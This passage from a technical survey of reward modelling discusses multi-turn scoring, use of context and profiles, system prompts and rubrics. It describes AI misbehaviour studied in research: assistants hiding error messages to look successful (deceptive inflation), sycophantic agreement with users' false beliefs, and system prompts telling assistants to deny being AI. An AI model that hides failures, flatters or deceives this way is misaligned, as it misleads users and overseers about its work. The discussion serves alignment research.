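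### Scoring turns and scoring whole conversations

A reward model that sees the entire conversation history still doesn't see what happens after the reply it is scoring. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that doesn't know enough to answer well and can either guess or ask the user for details. Annotators who see only these two replies can't know whether the question will lead to a better answer, and they may prefer the guess because users usually want a direct answer.

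Suppose a correct final answer is worth 10 points and a wrong one is worth 0. Answering with a guess is right 40% of the time, so it is worth 4 points on average. Asking the user a question first raises the chance of a correct answer to 90%, so it is worth 9 points minus 1 point for the user's lost patience, or 8. Asking is therefore the better reply, even though it looks like a delay.

With conversation-level feedback, annotators compare two finished conversations that started from the same request. The reward model learns a score $R$ for a whole conversation, and reinforcement learning then credits each reply with the score it can be expected to lead to:

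$$Q(h,y) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R(\text{finished conversation}) \mid h, y\,]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far and $y$ is the next reply. The average is over everything the user and the chatbot might write after $y$. The full version also subtracts the penalty for drift.

Shani and colleagues tested this with small language models playing a teacher and a student. Gemini Ultra, a much larger model, supplied the preferences. One teacher learned from comparisons of single replies, which Gemini judged by their likely effect on the whole lesson. Another learned from comparisons of complete lessons. Gemini preferred the second teacher's lessons 55% of the time when the models had 770 million parameters and 82% of the time when they had 3 billion.

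In another version, the researchers played the lesson to its end after each of the two replies and compared the results. This did no better than judging the replies directly. They suggest that such a forecast goes out of date during training because it assumes the teacher will continue as it did before. All the preferences came from a language model, Gemini, so the experiment shows that conversation-level training better fits Gemini's preferences about lessons, and people might judge differently.

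A single conversation-level label also contains little information about which reply was good. If two ten-turn conversations differ by independent amounts of similar size at each turn, the difference at any one turn has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ with the total difference. Developers therefore need many more labels to identify the good replies.

Later work has combined the two levels or changed the training method. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, describes methods that train a language model directly on preferences between whole conversations, without a separate reward model. *InterMT* (2025) contains human judgments of both single turns and entire conversations involving text and images. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) scores every turn and gives the turns different weights, citing evidence that early turns disproportionately affect how people rate a conversation.

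### Whether reward models use the history

Giving a reward model the conversation history doesn't guarantee that the history will affect the score. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained a standard reward model on HH-RLHF and then deleted more and more of the context (the earlier conversation and the current request). Accuracy fell from 72.0% with the full context to 68.5% with the first 90% removed, so the model kept 84% of its advantage over guessing.

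The researchers deleted text from the beginning of the context, so the last words of the user's request remained. They also found that the information needed to judge a response tends to come near the end. A small drop could therefore mean that judging responses in HH-RLHF rarely requires the earlier turns. A few hand-edited cases were a stronger sign of trouble. The researchers changed the context so that a good response no longer suited it, and the response still received a fairly high score.

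They also measured attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different parts of a text. In some layers, the special markers at the start and end of the context received 89% of the attention, the response 6% and the context itself 5%. The 5% may understate how much the model used the context, because the marker that follows the context can carry a summary of it.

Their remedy, AttnRM, has a language model pick out the parts of the context that matter for judging the response. Training then minimises

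$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) - \lambda_1 Z + \lambda_2 J$$

where $Z$ is the average strength of attention to the relevant parts and $J$ measures how unevenly the model spreads it. The last term stops the model from meeting the target by fixing on a couple of words.

Average accuracy on four sets of unfamiliar comparisons rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. The difference was larger between chatbots trained with the two reward models. On summaries of Reddit posts, the AttnRM chatbot won 62% of comparisons with the standard one and lost 29%. On requests for help, it won 38% and lost 22%. A summary has to match the post, so it makes sense that attention to the context helped most there.

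Long histories cause further problems. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *LongRM* that even leading reward models failed to base their judgments consistently on long contexts. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as the record to be judged grows. The swap test for personalised reward models also works here. If replacing the history with one from another conversation hardly changes the scores on pairs where the history should matter, the model isn't using it.

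### When the conversation already reveals the user

A conversation and a user profile often contain the same information. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) measured how this overlap affects the value of a profile. The researchers took 1,000 requests from a Chinese AI assistant's logs and gave each a profile covering the user's age group, education, region, stage of life, device type, use of AI and feedback habits. Seven assistants answered every request with and without the profile. A reward model trained on users' behaviour then chose between the two answers.

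| Earlier turns in the conversation | Preference for the answer written with the profile |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| One | 42.7% |
| Two or three | 41.5% |
| Four or more | 39.6% |

We would expect some decline because the two variables carry overlapping information. Suppose users' taste for detail has a variance of 1, and we can estimate it from a profile with an error variance of 2 and from each turn of conversation with an error variance of 1. If the errors are independent and everything is normally distributed, the expected squared error after $n$ turns is $1/(1+n)$ without the profile and $1/(1.5+n)$ with it. The profile lowers the expected squared error by 0.33 at the start, 0.10 after one turn and 0.02 after four, because each turn leaves less error to remove, even though the profile itself stays equally accurate.

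Using a profile must have done some harm, because the figures fall below 50% and overlap would only make a profile redundant. Most of the assistants wrote shorter answers when they had the profile, and the more an assistant shortened its answers, the lower the reward model scored them. This harm may have cancelled out the profile's benefit at the start of a conversation and outweighed it later.

Giving the reward model itself the profile raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 81.9% on 800 pairs of responses, with preferences taken from users' behaviour. The gain was 14 points when the responses differed in style and 6 when they differed in how well they fit a long-term preference. There was no gain when the difference was recognition of the user's current state or underlying need, presumably because the conversation already revealed these.

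Human annotators, who saw the conversation but not the profile, picked the better style 80.7% of the time. The reward model did so 62.0% of the time without the profile and 76.0% with it. The conversations seem to have contained more information about style than the model could extract, and the profile partly made up for that. A model that extracted more from conversations might need the profile less. The preferences are somewhat uncertain because many came from users who had asked for a second answer, which the researchers assumed they preferred to the first.

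### When annotators and reward models see different things

In the same study, a reward model preferred the answer written without the user's profile in 54.8% of comparisons when it could see the profile and 62.5% when it could not. Without the profile, an adjustment that suits a particular user can look arbitrary.

Annotators often know things that the reward model doesn't. For example, people who judge answers to their own questions know why they asked. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a site where users vote on answers from chatbots that search the web. Three experts judged 100 of its conversations and, leaving out ties, agreed with the original users 68% of the time. Some of the disagreement must be noise, but the experts also had to guess what the users wanted.

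Annotators may also have opened the sources that an answer cites. Suppose a citation is worth 1 point if the source supports the claim and −2 if it doesn't, and 90% of the citations in the dataset support their claims. A reward model that can't check the sources will score any citation at roughly the average, $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.7$. A chatbot trained on this reward gets as much for an invented source as for a real one, even though the annotators checked every link.

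Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied scientific questions where human annotators could open the sources and AI judges could not. When the researchers swapped the web addresses within an answer's reference list, so that links led to the wrong papers, the judges' preference for the answer fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6 to 20 for wrong dates or scrambled titles. People also penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, while the judges did not clearly do so. Access to the sources can't explain that difference, because the mismatch is visible in the text. The study also had only 169 comparisons.

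The mismatch can go the other way when a chatbot uses tools. The record may contain search results, error messages and program output that the annotator never opened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case. In their model, a person who sees only part $o$ of what happened forms a belief about the rest and judges the expected value:

$$\Pr(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,\{\mathbb{E}[G \mid o_1] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid o_2]\}\big)$$

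$G$ is the true value of everything that happened, and $\beta$ again measures how consistently the person chooses. Standard training then learns how good the work looks to the person.

Suppose an assistant has to install a program, and the attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message −4, and a failure with a hidden message −5, because it is harder to fix. An ordinary attempt is worth $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-4) = 1$, and an attempt that suppresses error messages is worth 0.5. But when the log shows no message, the user may think that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. If the user gives a hidden failure only a 20% chance, an empty log looks worth −1, and suppressing errors looks worth $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 2.5$. Training favours it unless the user's suspicion exceeds 80%. (The set-up is Lang and colleagues', but these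 numbers are invented.)

They call this deceptive inflation. The opposite failure is overjustification, where the assistant accepts a worse result to make its good work visible. It might print a long log that the user doesn't want, because without output a finished job looks unfinished. Lang and colleagues prove that when what people see follows deterministically from what happened, any policy that comes from training on how things look and isn't truly optimal must show at least one of the two failures.

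Giving the reward model output that annotators didn't see does not correct their labels. If annotators never opened the error log, their choices don't depend on its contents, and a reward model that reads the log will correctly learn that errors made no difference to them. Developers could instead include the annotators' beliefs in the training formula. In four small simulations, this led to the best policy three times and standard training never did, though the researchers attributed one of the successes to luck. Even if developers know the beliefs exactly, the labels may not determine the reward. A successful installation looks the same to annotators whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so their choices reveal only an average of the rewards for the two cases.

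Search Arena voters may have rewarded answers for having citations, whether or not the citations were relevant. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. In a Bradley-Terry model, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had 0.27, as one would expect if few voters opened the links. These are only correlations, though, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. If voters did overlook relevance, a reward model with access to the cited pages would still learn from these votes that relevance hardly matters.

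### Rewarding agreement with the user

The main danger of including the history is that users state opinions in it, and these predict which responses they will approve of. A reward model that sees these opinions can learn to reward agreement. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o over it in 2025. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that responses matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred in comparisons, even after they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

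*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates how such a preference grows in training. If the learned reward favours agreement with a false belief by 0.3 and the penalty for drift is weak, with $\tau = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{3} \approx 20$. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 83% of the time afterwards.

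Researchers tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The responses that agreed had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others. The reward models do not simply reward flattery, since corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts.

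*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five reward models dropped a right answer when the user suggested another one. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the rate ranged from 22% to 55%. The researchers tried to remove the direction that corresponded to agreement from each model's internal representation. For one model, this lowered the rate from 50% to 36% on MMLU but raised it from 76% to 89% on school mathematics problems.

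Whether annotators prefer flattery is less clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three datasets validated the user's claims.

| Dataset | Winner more agreeable | Equal | Winner less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
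| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the responses differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest when the user was right. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response had a 23-percentage-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment.

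Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they share the beliefs those prompts express. Community Alignment fits this conjecture poorly, since most of its participants chose their own topics and it still has the smallest gap. But all its responses came from one language model and may therefore have differed less in agreeableness, so the conjecture needs a proper experiment.

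A reward model can learn to favour agreement even from annotators who never want flattery. Suppose users are right 80% of the time, and annotators value agreement at +1 when the user is right and −1 when the user is wrong. If the hidden variable, whether the user is right, can't be inferred by the reward model, it learns to value agreement at +0.57, by the same arithmetic as in the jargon example. More capable reward models should show less of this bias, and in *One Bias After Another* the larger of two related models dropped fewer right answers on MMLU (22% compared with 35%).

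Information about the user can also increase sycophancy after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 assistants messages designed to elicit unjustified agreement, such as a false claim made with emotional pressure. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long unrelated conversation about science and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 points. The users were synthetic and the messages were written to suit them, so real profiles may have a smaller effect. The experiment also tested assistants rather than reward models, though reward models take the same kind of text as input.

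### Which facts should change the answer

Developers need to separate details that change which answer serves the user best from details that only reveal which answer the user hopes for. Withholding everything users say about themselves would remove cues for flattery, but it would also remove facts the answer depends on, such as a nut allergy. A nurse and a parent asking about a child's medicine need different vocabulary and detail. If either of them wrongly believes that a double dose is safe, the reply should address the mistake, but the safe dose stays the same. A stated belief can therefore rightly change what an answer covers without changing its conclusion.

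The same topic can involve both kinds of fact. "I'd rather take the train" should change a travel plan, but "I'm sure the train is faster" should not change the journey times the assistant gives. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader similarly separates claims that evidence can refute from values and personal experiences, and counts agreement as a fault only where the claim called for correction or qualification. Across the 14 assistants, the rate of unjustified agreement also varied with how users expressed themselves, from 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement to 14% when the user seemed open to it. A user's impatience may be a reason to answer more gently or briefly, but it isn't evidence for the claim.

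One remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \tau \log \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\tau} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\tau} \mid \text{corrects}]}$$

or zero if this is negative. The averages cover the original model's responses to the prompt. If every response that agrees scores 0.3 more than every response that corrects, $\lambda$ is 0.3, and the model in the earlier example stays at 20%. The penalty doesn't bring agreement below that level. It also applies only to prompts with a false belief, so somebody has to identify them. Penalising agreement everywhere would punish the chatbot for confirming things that are true. Invariance penalties face the same difficulty, because agreement and correctness go together whenever users are usually right.

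*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tested a penalty on a reward model built from an explicit list of behaviours. A language model following Anthropic's written principles for Claude provided the preference labels. Although those principles discourage sycophancy, the fitted reward gave it a positive weight. A strong penalty reduced but did not eliminate the effect on scores of whether the user had said they liked or disliked a text.

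A developer could also average out the effect of the answer the user hopes for. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for correctness and 2 points for agreeing with the user, and that answer A is correct and B is not. If the user suggests B, the model scores B higher by 1. If the user suggests A, it scores A higher by 3. Averaging each answer's scores under both suggestions puts A ahead by 1, which is the right value. The user's allergy, expertise and other needs stay in the input both times.

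This works exactly only if agreement adds the same amount in both cases. It also works poorly when a response refers to what the user said, since "that's a common mistake" makes no sense after a correct suggestion. Some statements can't be sorted in advance because they combine two kinds of information. "As a doctor, I know this is safe" includes a fact about the user's expertise, which should affect the level of detail, and a claim about safety, which the reward model should judge on the evidence.

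## Deployment context: system prompts, tasks and labelling instructions

The operator, the company that builds a product on a language model, decides part of the context before the user types anything. It usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions given to the model at the start of every conversation and normally hidden from users. The system prompt can set the assistant's role and tone, the topics it covers and the requests it refuses.

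The same response can be right in one product and wrong in another. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that should be brief and a research assistant that should go into detail. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compares definitions of armed robbery. A terse, highly formal definition suits a request for precise legal wording, while a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that sees only a request to define armed robbery has to give each definition the same score in both settings, so its ranking will be wrong in one of them.

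### The question behind a label

Labelling instructions are also part of the context, because the same annotators can label the same text differently depending on the question. Suppose 30% of people find a joke offensive, and a company's policy bans jokes on that subject. If annotators are asked whether they find the joke offensive, 30% say yes. If they are asked whether most people would find it offensive, and they judge public opinion correctly, nobody says yes. If they are asked whether it breaks company policy, everybody says yes.

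*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains how annotators' role depends on the question they are asked. When asked about company policy, they act as an extension of the designers, who can overrule any answer they think is wrong. When asked what most people would find offensive, annotators provide evidence about the community. A developer can also ask a representative panel whether the system should be able to produce a particular joke, which gives the panel some authority over the designers.

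Disagreement among annotators applying a company policy comes from mistakes, which the designers can catch by checking labels against their own answers. Members of a representative panel are supposed to express different views, so their level of agreement doesn't measure the quality of their labels. If a developer pools labels from both projects without recording which question the annotators were asked, the reward model can't distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion.

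*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the question people are asked matters when the reward stays the same. People compared short routes in a driving game where each move cost 1 point, a coin earned 1 and reaching the goal earned 50. Sometimes one route had collected more points so far while the other showed better decisions. Changing only the question moved people's choices towards one of these standards, though the effect was statistically significant only for some combinations of standard and setting. Training people to apply a standard worked better, but in a new domain the training had no effect for one of the standards, perhaps because participants were tired. The researchers point out that these standards differ mainly in tasks with several steps, so the effect may be smaller when people compare single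 chatbot replies.

Yu and colleagues note that many public datasets don't document what question the annotators answered, so developers often reuse labels without knowing what the question was. The best-known example is HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as plain-text formatting. Writing out the preference behind each pair helped the researchers avoid such conflicts.

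If the dataset records the labelling instructions, the developer can train the reward model with them as an input and then, when scoring responses, enter whichever instruction fits the product. This requires overlap, meaning that each instruction has to appear with many kinds of prompt.

### Two sources of error

A reward model can go wrong because it misjudges which context applies, or because it misjudges the responses within that context. Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that separates these errors. Let $\Delta_z$ be the true difference in value between two responses in context $z$, and $p(z \mid x)$ the probability of that context given the prompt. If the target reward is the average over contexts, the true difference is

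$$\Delta = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\Delta_z$$

The model has its own estimates of both quantities, so its difference is $\hat\Delta = \sum_z \hat p(z \mid x)\,\hat\Delta_z$. Subtracting this from the true difference, then adding and subtracting $\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\hat\Delta_z$, gives

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\big(\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big) + \sum_z \hat\Delta_z\,\big(p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)\big)$$

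The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\big|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big| \;+\; \sum_z \big|\hat\Delta_z\big|\,\big|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)\big|$$

The first sum is the error in predicting preferences given the context. The second is the error in inferring the context, which is weighted more heavily in contexts where the model rates the responses very differently.

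Suppose 80% of the people who send a certain request are using a customer-service chatbot and 20% are using a research assistant. A short answer is worth 2 more than a long one in customer service and 3 less in research, so on average it is worth $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 3 = 1$ more. A reward model estimates these differences as 1.5 and −2, and treats the two products as equally likely. Its estimate of the average difference is $0.5 \times 1.5 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.25$, so it wrongly ranks the long answer first. The error is 1.25, and the bound is 1.65, with 0.6 from prediction and 1.05 from inference. Correcting only the probabilities would put the short answer ahead by 0.8, while correcting only the differences would still leave it behind by 0.5.

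If there is just one true context $c$ and the model guesses $\hat c$, the bound becomes

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

A wrong guess then adds no error if the model would score the responses the same way in both contexts. The general version can overstate the harm. If the model put the short answer ahead by 2 in both products, the wrong probabilities would not change the result, but the second sum would still be 1.2. An ordinary reward model also never calculates $\hat p$, so the bound is more useful for deciding what to improve than for measuring an existing model's error.

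Making the context more detailed reduces the error in prediction but increases the error in inferring the context. With no context, there is nothing to infer, and all of the error is in prediction. At the other extreme, the context could be "the preferred response is B". Prediction is then trivial, but inferring the context is as hard as the original problem. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off is smooth between these extremes, and that an intermediate context such as a system prompt could settle many comparisons at once.

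### Preference reversals

Their dataset of preference reversals, which includes the pineapple-on-pizza essays, measures the prediction error almost in isolation. Each pair of responses appears with two contexts that reverse the preference. One version of the dataset states each context as a criterion, such as a formal tone that emphasises technical detail, and the other describes the situation behind the request. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on reversals and ordinary comparisons, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

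| Reward model | No context | Stated criterion | Described situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

These 2024 results come from data that GPT-4 Turbo generated, and the researchers deliberately made the preferences clear once the context was known. The fine-tuned model also had the advantage of training on the same kind of example. On a separate dataset, where system prompts supplied the context, it scored 78.7%, still ahead of the original Mistral model (67.9%) and GPT-4 Turbo (64.0%), but by much less than the 98.5% result would suggest.

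Models sometimes ignored the context. The researchers added an instruction to ordinary comparisons saying that they wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. On one dataset, the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct still agreed with 86.5% of the original labels, compared with 88.3% without the instruction. Agreement fell to 30.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 29.3% for the fine-tuned model. Even these figures are high. The fine-tuned model agreed with 91.3% of the labels without the instruction, so reversing all its rankings would have reduced agreement to 8.7%.

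The researchers also tested using the same context for many requests. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test pairs as each of five invented users would, and the fine-tuned model then predicted these labels from each user's written profile.

| Context given to the fine-tuned model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
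| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| True profile | 80.3% |

With a profile inferred from 32 choices, the model scored only 4 points lower than with the true profile. Even with the true profile, it was wrong nearly 20% of the time. Some of these errors may come from the labels, since GPT-4 Turbo matched its own labels only 73.8% of the time when it scored the responses separately. Accuracy fell from 98.5% with criteria to 96.2% with situations and 80.3% with profiles. This fits the conjectured trade-off, but the profile test used a different set of labels, so the comparison isn't clean. Real users are also less consistent than invented ones.

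Context can reveal which response the voter preferred, as a test with real votes from Chatbot Arena shows. When GPT-4 generated a context from the request and the two responses, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4's input also included which response had won, accuracy rose to 90.9%. The second kind of context comes close to stating "the preferred response is B", and no developer would have it when scoring new responses.

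### Principles and system prompts as inputs

More recent work has tested whether reward models can follow written standards they did not see in training. Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 150 principles, such as avoiding jargon or giving illustrative examples, and tested it on 50 others. It ranked responses correctly 81.9% of the time, about as well as GPT-4.1 (82.5%). The model it was built on scored 71.3% when given the same principles.

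A version that the researchers trained and tested without principles scored 67.4%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because some of the ten language models that wrote the responses did better under almost any principle. The benefit of the principles is therefore closer to 15 points than to 32. Language models, including GPT-4.1, also provided the reference rankings. Two annotators then checked each ranking, but GPT-4.1 still had an advantage in this test.

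Zhou and Li put the setting in the request itself, as in the example about armed robbery, and tested 24 reward models. The highest accuracy was 70.0% when choosing between two responses and 49.3% when choosing among four, where guessing would give 25%. The models had all the context they needed, so most of their errors were in prediction. Language models wrote the requests after seeing the responses, and people checked only a fifth of the examples, so some of the errors may reflect debatable labels. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) found that describing a user's values or preferred style raised accuracy by an average of about 12 points over a no-context baseline near chance.

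Human labels are scarcer. *RLBFF* (2025) introduces a test with 487 examples in which three annotators agreed on whether a response met a specific standard, such as avoiding repetition or including key information. These standards are narrower than a typical system prompt, but the labels don't depend on a language model's prediction of what people want.

A system prompt can also have less effect on a reward model's scores when a long conversation follows it. *SyRuP* (2026) therefore keeps the system prompt as a separate input that the reward model uses each time the chatbot chooses a token. The reward model is trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Each training example contains a system prompt $s$, a request $x$, a response $y^+$ that follows $s$ better, and a response $y^-$ that follows it less well. The model learns to score how well a response follows the operator's instructions,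 which may differ from how well it serves the user.

### Rubrics as a guess about the context

If a request comes without a standard for judging responses, a language model can write one from the request, as a checklist called a rubric. A judge then uses the rubric to compare responses. In the terms of the bound, the rubric is an inferred context. *RubricBench* measures how much bad inference harms these comparisons by replacing the judge's own rubric with one that human experts wrote from the request alone.

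| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with rubrics they generated themselves. In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The generated rubric covered only the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed 3%. The gap was largest for safety because the generated rubrics often left out the need to refuse. One method scored 25% on safety with generated rubrics and 91% with human ones. Generating more rubrics and revising them did not close the gap.

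Even with the human rubric, the best judges were wrong about 15% of the time. Some noticed that a response failed a requirement but still chose that response because its explanation was clearer, so a rubric may need to mark which items are compulsory.

Other evidence suggests that a bad rubric is worse than none. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge averaged 87.0% on general benchmarks without a rubric, 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself, and 87.2% with rubrics learned from data. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that a judge trained to work with a rubric writer scored 85.5% on RewardBench without the rubrics and 79.4% with them.

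Differences in the test data may explain why these results look inconsistent with the small gains in the table. *RubricBench* kept difficult pairs. In many of them, people had rejected a longer or better-formatted response, so a judge's general impression was often wrong. On ordinary benchmarks that impression is usually right, and a poor checklist distracts the judge from it. Before adding an inferred context, a developer should check that it improves accuracy on requests like those the product will receive.

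### What labellers believe the system can do

Annotators may also consider what the finished system will be able to do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the short road is worth 10 if the car stays on it and −100 if the car falls, and the long road is worth 6. The short road is the better choice only if the chance of falling is below 3.6%. A labeller who thinks the chance is 1% will prefer the short road, because its expected value would be 8.9. If the trained car actually falls 10% of the time, the short road's expected value is −1.

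Their model of preferences replaces the value of what happened with the value the labeller expects:

$$\Pr(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\Big[\sum_{t \in 1} A^{b}(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t \in 2} A^{b}(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big)$$

Here $A^b(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is in situation $s$ than the behaviour the labeller expects, assuming the system then continues as expected. The multiplier $\alpha$ measures consistency. The full formula also gives later steps less weight. The ideal belief is the one whose labels produce the best trained system, which may be a belief that the system will make mistakes.

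In a small simulated world with cliffs, the researchers varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated labeller believed it did. When the agent never moved at random, the average return was 7.92 if the labeller believed this and 3.47 if the labeller believed half the moves were random. When half the moves were random, the average return was −7.36 if the labeller knew this and −8.45 if the labeller believed none were. Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of four cases. The exception was an agent with 10% random moves, which did better when the labeller assumed none.

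The researchers then tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices. They randomly assigned participants to watch a video of a self-driving car obeying traffic laws, a video of the car drifting between lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone was told that their answers would help improve the car, then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. Participants who saw the crashes preferred cautious driving more often than those who saw the good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

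This is decent evidence that beliefs can matter, with some reservations. The researchers recruited 259 people but analysed only 46 per group, after excluding those who failed attention checks and a few at random to equalise the groups. They also kept only answers given with extreme confidence. The crash video might simply have made people think about accidents. However, GPT-4 rated the comments of participants who saw it as more critical of the car's skills.

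The same thing could happen with chatbots. A labeller who expects the finished assistant to make arithmetic mistakes may prefer a reply that sends the user to a calculator, even if the other reply gets the sum right. Giving the reward model the labeller's belief as an input would help only if the developer knew which belief to enter when using the model later. Dandekar and colleagues recommend correcting labellers' beliefs by telling them about the system's limitations or showing them its current behaviour between rounds of labelling. The examples have to be representative, because unrepresentative ones could steer labellers towards the answers a company wants.

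*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) deals with evaluators' mistaken beliefs about what a system has already done. If an evaluator praises a robot for grasping a ball when its hand is only in front of the ball, training should treat the praise as approval of grasping, because that is what the evaluator believed happened. This requires a model of the evaluator's beliefs, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can specify one exactly.

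### Missing, false and self-serving context

A reward model without a system prompt still reflects assumptions about the setting. In the test with five invented users, the fine-tuned model without a profile matched the preferences of two users only 31% and 37% of the time, well below chance, because its default preferences happened to oppose theirs. A developer can choose the default by averaging over likely products or by training the model on examples with an empty system prompt and labels that suit a general audience.

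False context is a different problem, because a reward model that follows context well will follow false context too. Suppose a hospital's assistant can include a detailed dosing table in its answer. The table is worth 2 if the user is a nurse and −10 if the user is a frightened parent who may misread it. If the system prompt says that all users are nurses and this is true with probability $q$, including the table is worth

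$$2q - 10(1-q) = 12q - 10$$

which is positive only if $q$ is above 83%. A hospital that makes staff log in could easily meet this threshold, while a public website that takes the user's word for it might not. For a choice between formal and informal wording, where a mistake costs little, a much less reliable statement would be enough.

Even accurate context can work against the user. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial products. Nearly every product had at least one instruction that protected users, but about 40% had at least one that worked against them. One system prompt told the assistant never to say it was an AI. Another told it to assume a computer command had succeeded if the expected output didn't appear. A reward model trained only to reward compliance would give higher scores to a chatbot that lied about being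 human or hid a failed command.

Withholding the system prompt would be a poor remedy because it would also hide protective instructions and legitimate choices about tone and scope from the reward model. *HIPO* (2026) instead uses separate AI judges, one to score compliance with the system prompt and another to score usefulness to the user. A developer who simply added the two scores would still reward hiding a refund policy if doing so gained 3 points for compliance and lost 2 for usefulness. Requiring a minimum usefulness score would rule it out, however high the compliance score.

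### Preferences that should hold in every context

Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment basic if it is meant to apply under all conceivable circumstances and non-basic otherwise. Most preferences between chatbot responses are non-basic. Pitis and colleagues give the examples of medical advice, where doctors and patients may need different answers, and etiquette, where customs vary from place to place.

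Lin and colleagues' audit offers candidates for basic preferences, including honesty about being an AI, truthful information, privacy and protection from manipulation, and grounds them in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But a rule can sound basic only because nobody has thought of an exception. For example, "prefer true statements" fails when a novelist wants a lying character. "Don't deceive the user" still holds in that case, because the novelist knows that the character is lying. Confirming cases can't prove that a preference is basic, however many there are, because a single reasonable exception would show that it isn't.

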